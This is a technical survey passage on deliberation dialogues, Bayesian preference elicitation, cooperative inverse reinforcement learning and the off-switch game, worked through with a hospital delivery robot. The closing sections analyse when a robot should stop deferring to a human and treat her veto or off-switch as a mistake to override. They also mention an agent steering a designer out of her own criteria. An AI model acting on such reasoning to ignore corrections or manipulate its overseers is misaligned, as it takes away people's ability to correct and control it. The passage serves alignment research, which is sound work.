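Both audiences accept the point about the wheels and discard the log. They differ only over arguments 1 and 2, which set speed against sleep. If nobody ranks these values, the two arguments defeat each other and the grounded rule accepts neither, as with the two arguments about Nixon. Ranking the values resolves the deadlock, but the framework does not supply a ranking.

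A new proposal can sometimes make the ordering of values irrelevant. Walton and colleagues use the example of a town meeting about no-fault car insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurer whoever caused the accident. Supporters say it would make insurance affordable, and opponents say it would be unfair because good drivers would pay for bad ones. People who rank fairness first reject the plan, while those who rank affordability first can accept it. A third argument is that more competition between insurers would also lower prices, and this proposal avoids the fairness objection. Given these arguments, Walton and colleagues conclude that the meeting should reject no-fault insurance and rely on competition. Similarly, in the hospital, somebody might suggest loading the robot earlier so that parcels arrive on time by the outer corridor.

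Walton and his colleagues prefer this method to calculating expected utility. They argue that people are bad at attaching numbers to their interests and often find out what they prefer only by working through a choice. Choosing between a fairer plan and a cheaper one is easier than giving the relative weights of fairness and affordability. They also argue that some risks are too great to accept for a small benefit, however unlikely the harm. They concede that a sufficiently broad utility function might reproduce the same choices.

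An ordering of values also has a serious weakness, because it contains no amounts. An audience that puts sleep first rejects the argument for the ward corridor whether the robot would save an hour and briefly wake one patient or save a second and wake the whole ward. The table of expected values for the two corridors distinguishes these cases, if somebody can supply the numbers.

### Whose criteria decide

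PARMA and the eight-stage protocol both deal with arguments about action, so a transcript may not show whether the participants are persuading or deliberating. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* separates the two by whose criteria decide the outcome. In a persuasion dialogue, the option has to meet the criteria of the person being persuaded, while in a deliberation the participants build a shared set of criteria and choose the option that fits it best.

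The paper illustrates this with two invented conversations in which the same three people, with the same tastes, choose different restaurants because the type of dialogue differs. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food at the lowest price, and Jane wants food that is good and healthy. In the first conversation, Harry persuades the others to go to a Thai restaurant by showing Jane that the food is healthy, and George that even with a taxi it costs no more than the Italian restaurant. In the second, nobody argues for a particular restaurant, and a criterion counts once one person has raised it and another has endorsed it. They settle on good food, atmosphere and wine, which both restaurants offer, and choose the Italian one because it is closer.

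The type of dialogue determines how much say an agent has when it serves a person. A robot trying to persuade its designer has to satisfy her criteria, whereas in a deliberation its own criteria count as much as hers. Hitchcock and colleagues contrast their protocol with TRAINS, a 1990s planning assistant for rail freight that put the human user's goal first. They regard their more equal arrangement as more general, but a designer may well prefer the unequal one.

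Participants can also exploit the ambiguity. If the robot cannot satisfy the designer's criteria, it could steer the conversation towards deliberation, and she might not notice that she had given up her right to insist on them. She can also commit herself to more than she intended. If she says that the ward corridor is noisy, she is suggesting quiet as one criterion for the group to consider in a deliberation, but committing herself to rejecting any noisy route in a persuasion dialogue where she is the one to be convinced.

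Walton, Toniolo and Norman, in *Dialectical Models of Deliberation, Problem Solving and Decision Making*, distinguish persuasion from deliberation differently. They argue that the issue stays fixed throughout a persuasion dialogue, while participants in a deliberation can reformulate it as circumstances change. Two people choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, for example, have a new choice to make when the shop owner brings out a tub of cherry.

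The two tests can give different answers. If the designer agrees to consider a third route but still insists on her own criteria, the second test counts her as deliberating and the first counts her as being persuaded. The first test is more useful for deciding who controls the robot, because adding options does not give anybody else a say in choosing between them.

### New facts and the value of arguing

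Walton, Toniolo and Norman (2014), in *Missing Phases of Deliberation Dialogue for Real Applications*, object that the eight-stage protocol lets participants add facts only during the Inform stage, although circumstances may change at any time. They propose a shared knowledge base that stays open while the participants argue. Their criticism is too strong, at least for the 2001 version, which lets participants return to Inform from any other stage and check facts during Revise.

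Their other complaint is harder to answer. The protocol does not determine when a group has deliberated enough, and it counts a dialogue without a decision as a failure even if everyone learned something from it. Walton, Toniolo and Norman offer ten criteria for judging a deliberation, including whether the participants considered all the proposals they should have, had accurate and complete information, and took the group's values into account. If time runs out before one proposal proves superior, they recommend a majority vote.

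They also report a simulation of how much volunteering information helps. Two programs had conflicting plans, each with about 50 actions and five objectives. Under one protocol, a program could object to an action and explain why when asked. Under the other, it could also disclose relevant circumstances without being asked. A dialogue succeeded if the programs agreed on the proposed action, or on an alternative that did not require either to give up a goal. Across 275 pairs of plans, with 20 to 80 conflicts per pair, 64.51% of dialogues succeeded with disclosure and 40.69% without it.

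The programs exchanged arguments under both protocols, so this result is evidence that volunteering information helps, not that arguing does. Kok, Meyer and colleagues tested the effect of arguing more directly in *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*. They gave programs their own goals and found that deliberation was more effective with a strategy of arguing than with a strategy without arguments.

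Agreement alone is a weak measure of success, since two programs can agree on a plan that both would reject if they knew more. In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) therefore check whether each program would still find the chosen action agreeable if it took into account everything that both know. In their simulations, two programs deliberate with value-based arguments, and the number of values, actions and arguments varies. Their baseline is a simple procedure for reaching consensus without arguments. All these experiments used programs whose goals or values the researchers had specified in advance, so they provide no evidence about people who discover what they want while talking.

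Walton, Toniolo and Norman also tested programs that chose their arguments strategically. With disclosure still allowed, these programs gave priority to objections that covered several conflicts at once. For example, a program would object that cutting off the water would prevent both building and running a field hospital, instead of mentioning only running it. The strategic programs resolved more conflicts than programs without this strategy while exchanging about the same number of arguments.

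## Choosing questions by their expected value

Walton and his colleagues distrust expected utility partly because people are bad at putting numbers on what they want. Researchers in Bayesian preference elicitation agree that this is hard. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) report that a significant share of people give inconsistent answers when asked to do it, even after training. They propose that an agent ask only the few questions whose answers would improve its decision, since it can usually decide well for a person without knowing everything she wants.

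### From a belief to a question

Chajewska and colleagues used prenatal diagnosis as their test case. Two tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, can detect Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both can cause a miscarriage. The usual advice was that every woman over 35 should have a test. They found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so the same advice could not suit everyone.

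Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, extended their method. An elicitation problem in these two papers has five parts:

- The belief covers the person's possible utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and plays the role of θ. Chajewska and colleagues estimate the prior from the recorded utilities of earlier patients.
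- The queries are the questions that the agent may ask. In Boutilier's version each has a cost, which covers things like the person's time and mental effort.
- The response model is the human model for answers to questions. Chajewska and colleagues treat every answer as correct, while Boutilier allows for mistakes and sets their rate at 3% in his experiments.
- The update applies Bayes' rule to each answer.
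- The stopping rule ends the questioning. Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss falls below a threshold. This is how far the agent expects its decision to fall short of the best one for this person. Boutilier's agent stops when further questions are not worth their cost.

Both papers use the standard gamble, which asks a person to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives, for example, the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise. Someone who prefers the certain outcome must value it at 0.7 or more. Traditional interviewers repeat the question with different probabilities until the person's preference switches, then start again with the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues' program moves between outcomes and estimates their values only as precisely as the decision requires. Its questions are also easier because most use probabilities far from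 the point where the person would find it hard to choose.

### What an answer is worth

To value a question, the agent considers each possible answer in turn. It works out what it would then believe, which decision it would make and how good it would expect that decision to be. The average over all the answers is the question's posterior expected utility (PEU). In the notation of Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, slightly simplified:

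PEU(q) = Σ P(r | q) · EU\*(b after r)

The sum is over the possible answers r, and EU\*(b) is the expected utility of the best decision under belief b. The expected value of information (EVOI) is the improvement over deciding immediately:

EVOI(q) = PEU(q) − EU\*(b)

The hospital robot could ask its designer whether speed or the patients' sleep matters more. If it doesn't ask, it takes the outer corridor, with an expected value of 6.8. Suppose her answer is certain to be right. With probability 0.6 she says "speed", and the robot takes the ward corridor for a value of 10. With probability 0.4 she says "sleep", and it takes the outer corridor for a value of 8. The PEU is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the EVOI is 9.2 − 6.8 = 2.4.

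Now suppose that she is in a hurry and gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whichever she wants:

| Her answer | Probability of this answer | Probability of θ1 (speed) afterwards | Best route | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Speed" | 0.56 | 0.86 | F, ward corridor | 8.57 |
| "Sleep" | 0.44 | 0.27 | Q, outer corridor | 7.45 |

The PEU falls to 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.45 = 8.08, and the EVOI falls to 1.28. The robot should ask only if asking reduces utility by less than the EVOI. For example, if interrupting the designer reduces utility by 2, the robot should ask when the answer would be perfectly reliable but not when it would be hurried.

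An even less reliable answer can be worth nothing. If the designer is right 55% of the time, "speed" raises the probability of θ1 from 0.60 to 0.65, which is below the two thirds needed to change the route, and "sleep" lowers it to 0.55. The robot would take the outer corridor in both cases, so it has no reason to ask. With these numbers, her answer has value only if she is right more than about 57% of the time.

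EVOI is never negative for an agent that updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) explains. At worst, the agent makes the decision it would have made anyway. This assumes the response model is right, since an agent that trusts a careless answer too much can end up worse off.

### Information that cannot change the decision

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain instead. This is the amount by which the agent expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about θ, whatever it has to decide:

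EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(r | q) · H(θ after r)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the agent is certain.

Suppose the hospital also has a garden path that is locked for the winter, and the robot thinks the designer is equally likely to favour or oppose using it. A reliable answer about the garden would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, while one about speed and sleep would remove only 0.97 bits, because the robot already leans towards speed. A robot that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the garden. The EVOI of that question is zero, because the answer would not help the robot choose a corridor. In general, extra information has no value for a decision exactly when some policy that ignores it is still optimal (*Revelation Control*, 2026).

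An even cruder measure of a question's value is how unpredictable its answer is. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of a program trying to learn a person's taste in films. If it asks about ice cream, the answer is hard to predict but provides no information about films.

Information gain is often easier to compute than EVOI, as Vendrov and colleagues acknowledge. It also has a guarantee when answers are reliable. According to *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010), an agent that always asks the most informative next question will identify the truth in an expected number of questions at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 100 equally likely hypotheses, the limit is about 5.6 times the minimum.

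Information gain also suits an agent that does not know what decisions it will face later. The robot may be able to use the garden answer in spring. Boutilier says that his method extends easily to a set of possible decisions, but the agent then has to predict which of them will come up. It may also have to predict who will make them and by what rule, a problem that *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) addresses.

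The cost of asking a question is harder to account for with information gain. *QUIVER* (2026), a system that asks people about trade-offs between objectives, has one type of question that costs 15% more than another, and chooses it only if it provides at least 15% more information. This rule can rank questions, but it cannot determine whether any of them is worth asking, because bits and costs are in different units. EVOI can, if someone has expressed the cost on the same scale as the outcomes.

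Researchers in experimental design have traditionally chosen experiments by information gain, but some now choose them by how much they improve the resulting decision. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) defines an "expected decision utility gain", which is essentially EVOI. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) found that in problems such as epidemic management, a much wider range of experiments leads to near-optimal decisions than information gain would suggest. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies EVOI to assistants that ask questions in natural language.

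### Looking more than one question ahead

EVOI can undervalue a question because its definition assumes that the agent will decide immediately after one answer. If the designer is right 55% of the time and her errors are independent, one answer cannot change the robot's route, so its EVOI is zero and a robot that looks only one question ahead will never ask the first question. But if she says "speed" twice, the probability of θ1 rises to 0.69, which is enough to change the route.

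Boutilier constructs a case where more is at stake. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones and dislikes the rest, but the system doesn't know which pair she loves. It can choose a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75, or an even gamble between any two neighbours, which would be worth about 0.95 for the right pair. One reliable answer can at best narrow the six pairs to two, and the best gamble is then worth only about 0.73. Since no single answer changes the decision, a one-step system takes the safe outcome without asking anything, even though a short series of questions would have found the pair.

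Finding the best series of questions means solving a POMDP. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The actions are the questions and the decisions, the observations are the answers, and any decision ends the process. Leaving out the discount that Boutilier applies to later rewards, the value of a belief is:

V(b) = max { EU\*(b), max over q of [ Σ P(r | q) · V(b after r) − cost(q) ] }

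The agent decides when the first term is larger and asks when the second is. The one-step rule replaces V with EU\* on the right, because it assumes that no more questions will follow.

The equation is hard to solve because the possible utility functions and the gambles to ask about both form a continuum. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of Boutilier's approximation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The program could then choose each question in hundredths of a second, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

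Systems therefore commonly look only one step ahead, and even that can be too slow. A shop with a million products has about 500 billion pairs it could ask a customer to compare. Vendrov and colleagues avoid checking them all by searching over hypothetical products, whose attributes can vary continuously, and then substituting the nearest real ones. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) assumes that utility is a sum of parts, each depending on a few attributes. This assumption made one-step EVOI fast enough for interactive use in a problem with 26 attributes. It also makes the questions easier to answer, since people can meaningfully compare options on no more than five or six attributes at a time.

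When each extra observation adds less the more the agent already has, always picking the best next one is guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible total. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that the value of information does not have these diminishing returns, because an agent may need several observations before it changes its decision. Choosing questions by looking one step ahead therefore loses this guarantee.

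Looking only one question ahead can still work well in practice. Chajewska and colleagues tested their one-step program on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, in a model with 108 outcomes. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. However, the largest single loss with the looser threshold was 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best.

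### Minimax regret

A small average loss is "cold comfort" to somebody who gets a bad decision, as Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, put it. They drop the prior and keep only a set of utility functions that are consistent with what the person has said. The regret of a decision under one of these functions is the amount by which it falls short of the best decision under that function. Its maximum regret is the largest such shortfall over the whole set. The agent chooses the decision with the smallest maximum regret:

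| Route | Regret if speed matters most | Regret if sleep matters most | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, ward corridor | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Q, outer corridor | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The robot takes the outer corridor, which guarantees that the designer loses at most 4, whichever she wants. The Bayesian calculation gives the same choice here. But if the probability of θ1 were 0.9, the Bayesian robot would switch to the ward corridor, for an expected value of 9 instead of 6.2, and risk a loss of 8. The minimax robot would stay with the outer corridor because it doesn't use probabilities.

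Boutilier and colleagues argue that bounds on a person's utilities are often much easier to obtain than a reasonable prior. They also report that procurement clients using automated elicitation wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they might miss, however small the odds of missing them.

Regret can also guide the choice of questions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, tested this on randomly generated planning problems with 50 unknown rewards each. One strategy always asked about the reward with the widest remaining range, and eventually cut total uncertainty to 15.6% of its original level. Another gave priority to rewards that affected either the current plan or its strongest rival. It brought maximum regret to zero faster than the first strategy, in fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, even though 67.8% of the uncertainty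 remained. As in the smaller garden path problem, most of what the agent didn't know made no difference to what it should do.

Regan and Boutilier's version of the worst-case guarantee doesn't allow for mistakes, so one wrong answer from the designer could exclude her true wishes from the set and void the guarantee. If the set is very large, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that an agent often cannot meaningfully limit its worst-case regret if it must make an irreversible decision early, even if a person can later tell it the true reward.

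An option that the agent would never choose can also change its decision. Suppose the robot could take a shortcut between the patients' beds, worth 15 if speed matters most and −2 if sleep does. The shortcut has a maximum regret of 10, so the robot rejects it. But adding the shortcut raises the outer corridor's maximum regret to 9, because the outer corridor now falls further short of the best option if speed matters most. The ward corridor's maximum regret stays at 8, so the robot switches to it.

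### What the method guarantees and what it cannot express

A Bayesian agent is guaranteed to make the best decision in expectation, given its prior and its response model. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of questions and the decision that follows if the agent solves the full POMDP, but an agent that looks one step ahead finds only the best single question to ask before deciding.

The guarantee also depends on how the agent compares the utilities of people it might be serving. Suppose we double both values for a designer who cares most about speed, from 10 and 6 to 20 and 12. That designer would still make the same choices, even between gambles. But the ward corridor now has an expected value of 12 and the outer corridor 10.4, so the robot changes its route. Boutilier warns in separate work that decisions based on averages over utility functions are sensitive in this way. Minimax regret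 is also sensitive to scale, because multiplying a utility function by ten multiplies its regrets by ten.

The mathematics does not ensure that the agent serves the person answering its questions. Boutilier notes that a system could use the same method to learn a customer's preferences and maximise its own profit, so the customer might want to hide them.

The robot chooses the question and the possible answers, so the designer can only pick one of those answers. She cannot challenge the question, for example by pointing out that the ward is empty tonight, ask why the robot is asking, or give a reason for her answer. In the deliberation about night deliveries, she came to want speed only for urgent parcels, but neither "speed" nor "sleep" expresses that. If she says "speed, because this is a blood sample", the robot records only "speed" and may apply it to a load of laundry an hour later.

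Boutilier says that any interaction with a user can reveal something about her utilities. An engineer could therefore add "Why do you ask?" to the list of possible answers and estimate how likely each type of designer is to say it. The robot would then treat the designer's question as evidence about θ, but the model would not require it to reply.

Some systems accept a wider range of answers. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets people say they want a film to be funnier or less funny than those on offer, though the system still chooses which quality to ask about. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) compares open-ended questions with choices between two options in a study of people's taste in news. The open-ended questions far outperformed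 the choices, even when the program had selected the options for their information gain.

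## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game

An assistance game makes the designer a second player, who can teach the robot through her own actions as well as by answering its questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is the best way to earn that reward.

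"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to give a robot its goals. First, a robot that watches people get their morning coffee and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. Engineers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the robot is watching someone do the task as efficiently as possible. A person who makes coffee that way doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

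### The parts of the game

An assistance game has two players, the person (H) and the robot (R), and the following parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players can see | Where the robot and the parcels are |
| A^H and A^R | The actions open to each player | The designer can carry a parcel herself, and the robot can take either corridor |
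| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How likely the robot is to arrive on time |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which only the person observes | Speed matters most, or sleep does |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward, which both players receive | The value of a delivery to the designer |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ | 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for sleep |
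| γ | A discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | A delivery tomorrow counts slightly less than one today |

At each step, both players see the state and choose an action. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, even though the game sets neither teaching nor learning as an explicit goal. Persuasion dialogues, by contrast, are zero-sum.

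### Reduction to a POMDP

Finding the best policies for cooperating players who each have private information is NEXP-complete in general, which is harder than solving an ordinary POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game is easier than this general case. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists an action for each possible θ. The person then takes the action listed for her own θ.

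The coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Only θ is hidden from the robot, and it never changes, so the POMDP's state is the pair (s, θ). A game with 100 states and two values of θ gives a POMDP with 200 states. The game therefore has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

The difficulty reappears in the number of actions available to the coordinator, who must choose a rule that gives the person's action for each value of θ. If the person has five actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. Games as large as building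 a house in Minecraft need further approximations.

The reduction finds the best pair of policies the two players could agree on before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is infeasible because nobody can program the person.

### Why teaching can beat demonstrating

In an expert demonstration, the person acts to earn the most immediate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to prove that this can be a poor way to teach a robot. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

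Suppose θ is 0.49. Her best immediate choice is two staples, which are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, a robot that expects an expert will conclude that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's production for an immediate loss of 0.02.

More generally, if she makes two staples, the total from both players is 92(1 − θ), and if she makes one of each, it is 51. One of each is therefore better for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot's best reply stays the same when she teaches this way, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Engineers who build robots that learn from experts should therefore expect experienced users to choose actions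 that teach the robot, even when an expert would act differently.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the size of this effect in a navigation problem on a grid. In the first half of the game, a simulated person steered the robot. The robot inferred a reward function from the path, and in the second half it had to collect reward on its own from a random starting point. The reward at each position was a weighted sum of three or ten features, with weights θ.

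The expert demonstrator only maximised reward. The teaching demonstrator also tried to show the robot a path whose features resembled those that a robot with the right θ would collect on average. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teacher visited both high-reward areas.

Across 500 random values of θ for each number of features, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. The robot lost the least reward when it assumed that the demonstrator was fairly reliable but not perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfection it couldn't distinguish between the many values of θ that predicted the same path. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment measures how much good teaching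 helps but not whether people teach this way.

### Actions that carry a message

A robot that knows it is being taught can learn more from each action, and a person who knows this can teach more efficiently. To choose well, she needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, stop the regress by requiring two rules to fit each other:

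- The person chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(a; θ)). Q is the total reward that the team can expect after a, including the effect of a on what the robot believes.
- The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the person's rule as its human model.

Q and the robot's interpretation of the action depend on each other, so a solution is a pair of mutually consistent rules. The person is then pedagogic, because she considers what her actions will teach, and the robot is pragmatic, because it takes this into account when interpreting them.

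Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated kitchen. The person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. Only the salad contains spinach. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and helps to make soup. A literal robot, which assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, fails to work out what she wants from the same actions.

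They also compared the two approaches with four possible recipes. The table gives the probability of cooking the right one:

| Simulated person | Literal robot, person who ignores what it learns | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very unreliable) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These gains come from simulations in which people follow the robot's human model exactly. Real people might settle on a different convention from the robot's. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Matching the colours works, but so does swapping them, as long as the person and the robot both do it. People usually settle on the more obvious convention, but both solve the equations equally well. A dialogue protocol avoids the problem by fixing what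 each move means before the dialogue starts.

### Solving some games in one round

Finding such a solution is still intractable in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a short calculation solves exactly. "Corrigible" here means open to correction by the person.

In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one more, then the robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2.

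If she puts her block at the side, a literal robot updates as if someone who wanted A would always do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. The probability of A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top, the probability of B rises to 1, and the robot completes B with a block at the side. She cannot get shape A whatever she does, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

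A pragmatic robot adds one round of reasoning by modeling a person who anticipates how a literal robot, which occasionally makes mistakes, would respond. If this person wants A, she starts at the side. If she wants B, she does slightly better by starting on top, because the literal robot is then certain of what she wants and less likely to make a mistake. Each shape now has its own first move, so the pragmatic robot interprets a block at the side as a request for A, however unlikely it had thought A was.

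Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round gives the best possible pair of policies if two conditions hold. Each goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares, and using them must not reduce the team's reward. The team then earns as much as if the robot had known θ from the start. Computation grows only with the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player. The office supplies game meets neither condition, because three actions cannot distinguish infinitely many values of θ, and the person with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 to send her signal.

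The proof also assumes a perfectly rational person in the limit, but the advantage of starting on top for B can be tiny, and a real person might not notice it. If she wants B but carelessly starts at the side, the literal robot, with its prior of 0.2 for A, will still build B, while the pragmatic robot will build A. In reply to earlier concerns of this kind, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome, whether or not the human model is accurate. This is true in the building task, but she has to know the convention to use that control.

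### The off-switch game

The clearest signal a person can send is to switch the robot off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. The robot has a plan and three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it. The plan is worth U to her.
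- It can announce the plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0.
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.

The person knows U but the robot does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this with an opening move in which Nature selects U at random.

In the hospital, let the plan be the ward corridor (F), and let "off" mean falling back on the outer corridor (Q). F beats Q by 4 if speed matters most, which has probability 0.6, and loses by 8 if sleep does:

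| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value compared with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Take F at once | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 | −0.8 |
| Fall back on Q | 0 | 0 |
| Let a faultless designer decide | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 | 2.4 |

Waiting gains the robot 2.4, the same as asking her a question and getting a reliable answer. The robot only needs to know whether U is positive, and it can infer that from her decision.

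Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two options if the person is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even if the robot were 99% sure that speed mattered most, waiting would be worth 3.96 and taking F at once 3.88.

The result depends on the link between the human's decision and U. If something random, such as lightning, determined whether the robot was switched off, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and being off, so it could not exceed the larger of the two.

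Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated customers who give a robot a noisy signal of what they want. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Designers could make it more willing to wait by adding uncertainty, but this made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more plans to choose from.

### A designer who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the designer gives the wrong instruction with probability e, whichever she wants. She blocks some good plans and allows some bad ones, so waiting is worth

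0.6 × (1 − e) × 4 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 2.4 − 5.6e

At e = 0.2, this is 1.28, and waiting is still the best choice. Waiting becomes worse than falling back on Q when e exceeds about 0.43.

The robot's confidence also matters. If p is its probability for θ1 (speed) and e stays at 0.2, taking F at once is worth 12p − 8 and waiting is worth 4.8p − 1.6:

| Probability that speed matters most | Take F at once | Wait for the designer |
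|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.80 | 1.28 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.24 |
| 8/9 (about 0.89) | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.95 | 3.40 | 2.96 |

The robot stops deferring when its probability for θ1 is above 8/9. If the designer vetoed F, the robot would treat the veto as a mistake, because its probability for θ1 would still be above 2/3, the threshold at which F becomes the better route.

A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β at 0.5, the designer would wrongly block F 12% of the time but wrongly allow it only 2% of the time, and the robot would defer until its probability for θ1 reached about 94%. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

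Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′ is how quickly this probability rises as the plan gets better. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain about U and the person's decisions depend strongly on it. The second term is the utility that would be lost through her corrections if they were independent of U.

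Ignoring a person can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation applies to competent adults if the robot is confident enough. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a program deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The program considers every value to her between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and waiting for her reply has an expected value of 40.5 if she never makes a mistake. If the program thinks her reply will be wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, it should book without asking.

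Neth points out that this does not contradict the theorem that free information never hurts, because an agent that defers has to obey the answer as well as hear it. At p = 0.95, the hospital robot would lose nothing by listening to the designer, but it would then take F whatever she said. One could reply that a robot with a sensible prior is right to override a probable mistake. Neth answers that the approach was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, and the right prior may be just as hard to specify.

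Neth also questions whether real agents would value listening. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard, so a practical agent could not be certain of this, and any doubt can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also refuse information, because the information might mislead it.

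*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that the result assumes a single round and that asking for feedback carries no penalty. Once p is above two thirds, the gain from consulting even a faultless designer is 8(1 − p). At p = 0.95 this is 0.4, so the robot would not ask if interrupting her lowered the payoff by 0.5.

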